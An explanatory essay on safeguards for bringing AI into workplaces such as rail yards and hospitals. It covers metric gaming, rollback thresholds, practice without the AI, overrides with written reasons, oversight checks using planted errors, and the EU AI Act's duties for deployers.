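Scott and colleagues call this "offense displacement", meaning that people commit fewer of the offenses a device records and more of those it doesn't. Drivers may have sped up to cover the same distance in fewer hours. This explanation is plausible, but small companies may have differed from the eight large ones in other ways, and the data end less than nine months after the rule took effect. The study gives good evidence that the rule did not quickly reduce crashes, and weaker evidence that it made the roads more dangerous.

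Anyone who looked only at the devices' logs would have called the rule a success. Similarly, if the freight yard counts how many hazards staff fix within a day, staff could improve that number by rushing repairs, so the railroad should also track injuries and derailments. *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI*, an opinion article in Occupational Health & Safety, recommends tracking the warning signs of fatal accidents separately from ordinary injuries, because minor injuries can become rarer while the risk of a disaster grows.

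The choice of measure can also hide harm to particular groups. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the US health system spends less for the same conditions.

Harm is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare, so one yard may need years of data or have to combine its figures with those of other yards. It is a warning sign when managers can report the latest compliance rate but don't know whether fewer people are getting hurt.

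### Decide in advance what restores the old practice

Once a railroad has paid for the cameras and reassigned its inspectors, its managers will be reluctant to admit that the change was a mistake. They should therefore agree beforehand on which results would lead them to bring the inspectors back. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) likewise recommends setting specific failure thresholds for withdrawing an AI system, but it is a perspective piece and does not test the recommendation.

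The federal waiver for automated track inspection has such a rule, but it depends only on track geometry. To also cover what people used to find, the yard could place harmless test hazards, including some of the kinds that only people found during the trial. It could then bring back full inspections on foot if staff and cameras together detect fewer than, say, 80% of them.

The railroad can return to the old method only if it keeps enough qualified inspectors employed or on call, which reduces its savings. The safeguard has failed if the railroad misses the threshold and responds by lowering it, or if too few people can still do the old job.

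### Keep records for learning apart from discipline

The yard's cameras will also record workers taking shortcuts. Managers could learn from these recordings that a procedure is impractical, but if they use the recordings to punish people, workers will hide their shortcuts and stop explaining them. Trust will take time to build, as with confidential reporting on railways.

The safeguards that Li and Zhao suggest for stories of failure, such as keeping them out of disciplinary files, would also suit these recordings. The railroad should also specify any exceptions in advance, such as deliberate sabotage. Under these rules, managers will sometimes see carelessness they cannot punish. If reports of close calls become fewer or vaguer after a disciplinary case, workers probably no longer believe the promise.

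### Schedule practice without the AI

The evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI in colonoscopy is mixed, but practicing without AI is a reasonable precaution where people may have to work through an outage. Occupational Health & Safety suggests such rehearsals, along with considering how well the organization would cope if its AI safety systems were unavailable for thirty days.

In the yard, inspectors could search one section a week without seeing the AI's alerts, while the AI keeps running. This would repeat the original comparison and let the railroad check whether inspectors find a smaller share of the hazards the AI detects than they did a year earlier. New inspectors may need more of these sessions, since they have never done the job without the AI.

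Practicing without the AI takes time, and inspectors may miss something it would have shown them. A supervisor who sees the AI's alerts can step in when a hazard is urgent. If managers often cancel the sessions because the yard is busy, inspectors will be out of practice when the system fails.

### Let staff override the AI and record why

An inspector who thinks the AI is wrong may know something the AI has no data on. She might ignore its alert about standing water, for example, because that part of the yard always floods after rain and drains within an hour. If she explains this, the railroad learns a piece of unwritten knowledge when it is useful, which is easier than asking her to write down everything she knows.

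Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people explain such decisions in their own words. A drop-down menu would be quicker but lose the detail about the rain. In an emergency, the inspector should act first and write the explanation later, since having to complete a form first could cause the kind of delay that may have harmed children in Pittsburgh.

The main risk is that staff will sometimes override correct alerts, so the railroad needs to check what happened after each override. A very low override rate may mean that the AI is very accurate or that people are approving its decisions without looking. Kasneci and Kasneci call the second situation "fictional human oversight". They suggest measuring how long reviewers spend on each case and how many planted errors the reviewers catch. If inspectors override 1% of the AI's decisions but catch 90% of planted errors, the AI is probably doing well.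 If they catch only 10%, their approval does little beyond creating a compliance record.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require "deployers", the organizations that use AI systems, to do some of this when the law classes a system as high-risk. High-risk uses include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance or behavior.

Deployers must assign people to oversee the AI system and give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health or safety, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

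An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses the Act lists, such as monitoring workers, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that EU safety laws regulate.

The Act supports the step on overrides by requiring that the people overseeing the system be able to reject its output. But the logs it requires record what the AI did, not what staff noticed, and six months of logs is too short to show a gradual loss of skill. The Act doesn't require deployers to study how work is actually done before they introduce AI, or to have staff practice without it.

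### Would these steps delay tools that save lives?

If an AI tool works, each month spent preparing to use it can lead to more deaths. If the CONCERN trial's full reduction in hospital deaths (0.4 percentage points) held elsewhere, waiting a year would result in about 40 more deaths at a hospital with 10,000 similar stays a year, and waiting three months would result in about 10.

For some patients, the alternative to AI is no care at all. An earlier pilot in Utah lets AI renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. State officials say this prevents lapses in medication and eases the load on doctors, particularly in rural areas (Fortune, 2026), but physicians warn that it puts patients at risk. Even that pilot began with doctors reviewing the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterward, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with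 Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

The best reply is that most of the steps delay removing people, not introducing AI. CONCERN's benefit came from adding an icon to the patient list while the hospitals kept their existing rules for calling help. A hospital can do the same on the first day and study its nurses' work while the software runs. Predicted benefits can also fail to appear, as happened with the logging rule for truck drivers. A hospital therefore shouldn't count lives as lost to delay until it has evidence that the tool saves them.

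The reply is weaker where staff are already scarce, because a rural doctor who spends an afternoon checking the AI's prescriptions has less time to see patients. There, the amount of checking should depend on how much harm an error could do, with perhaps a few weeks of review for a mild skin cream and much longer for a drug with dangerous side effects. A hospital has little reason to delay switching on a tool like CONCERN, which a large randomized trial already supports, but it would still need separate evidence before cutting back on nurses' checks.
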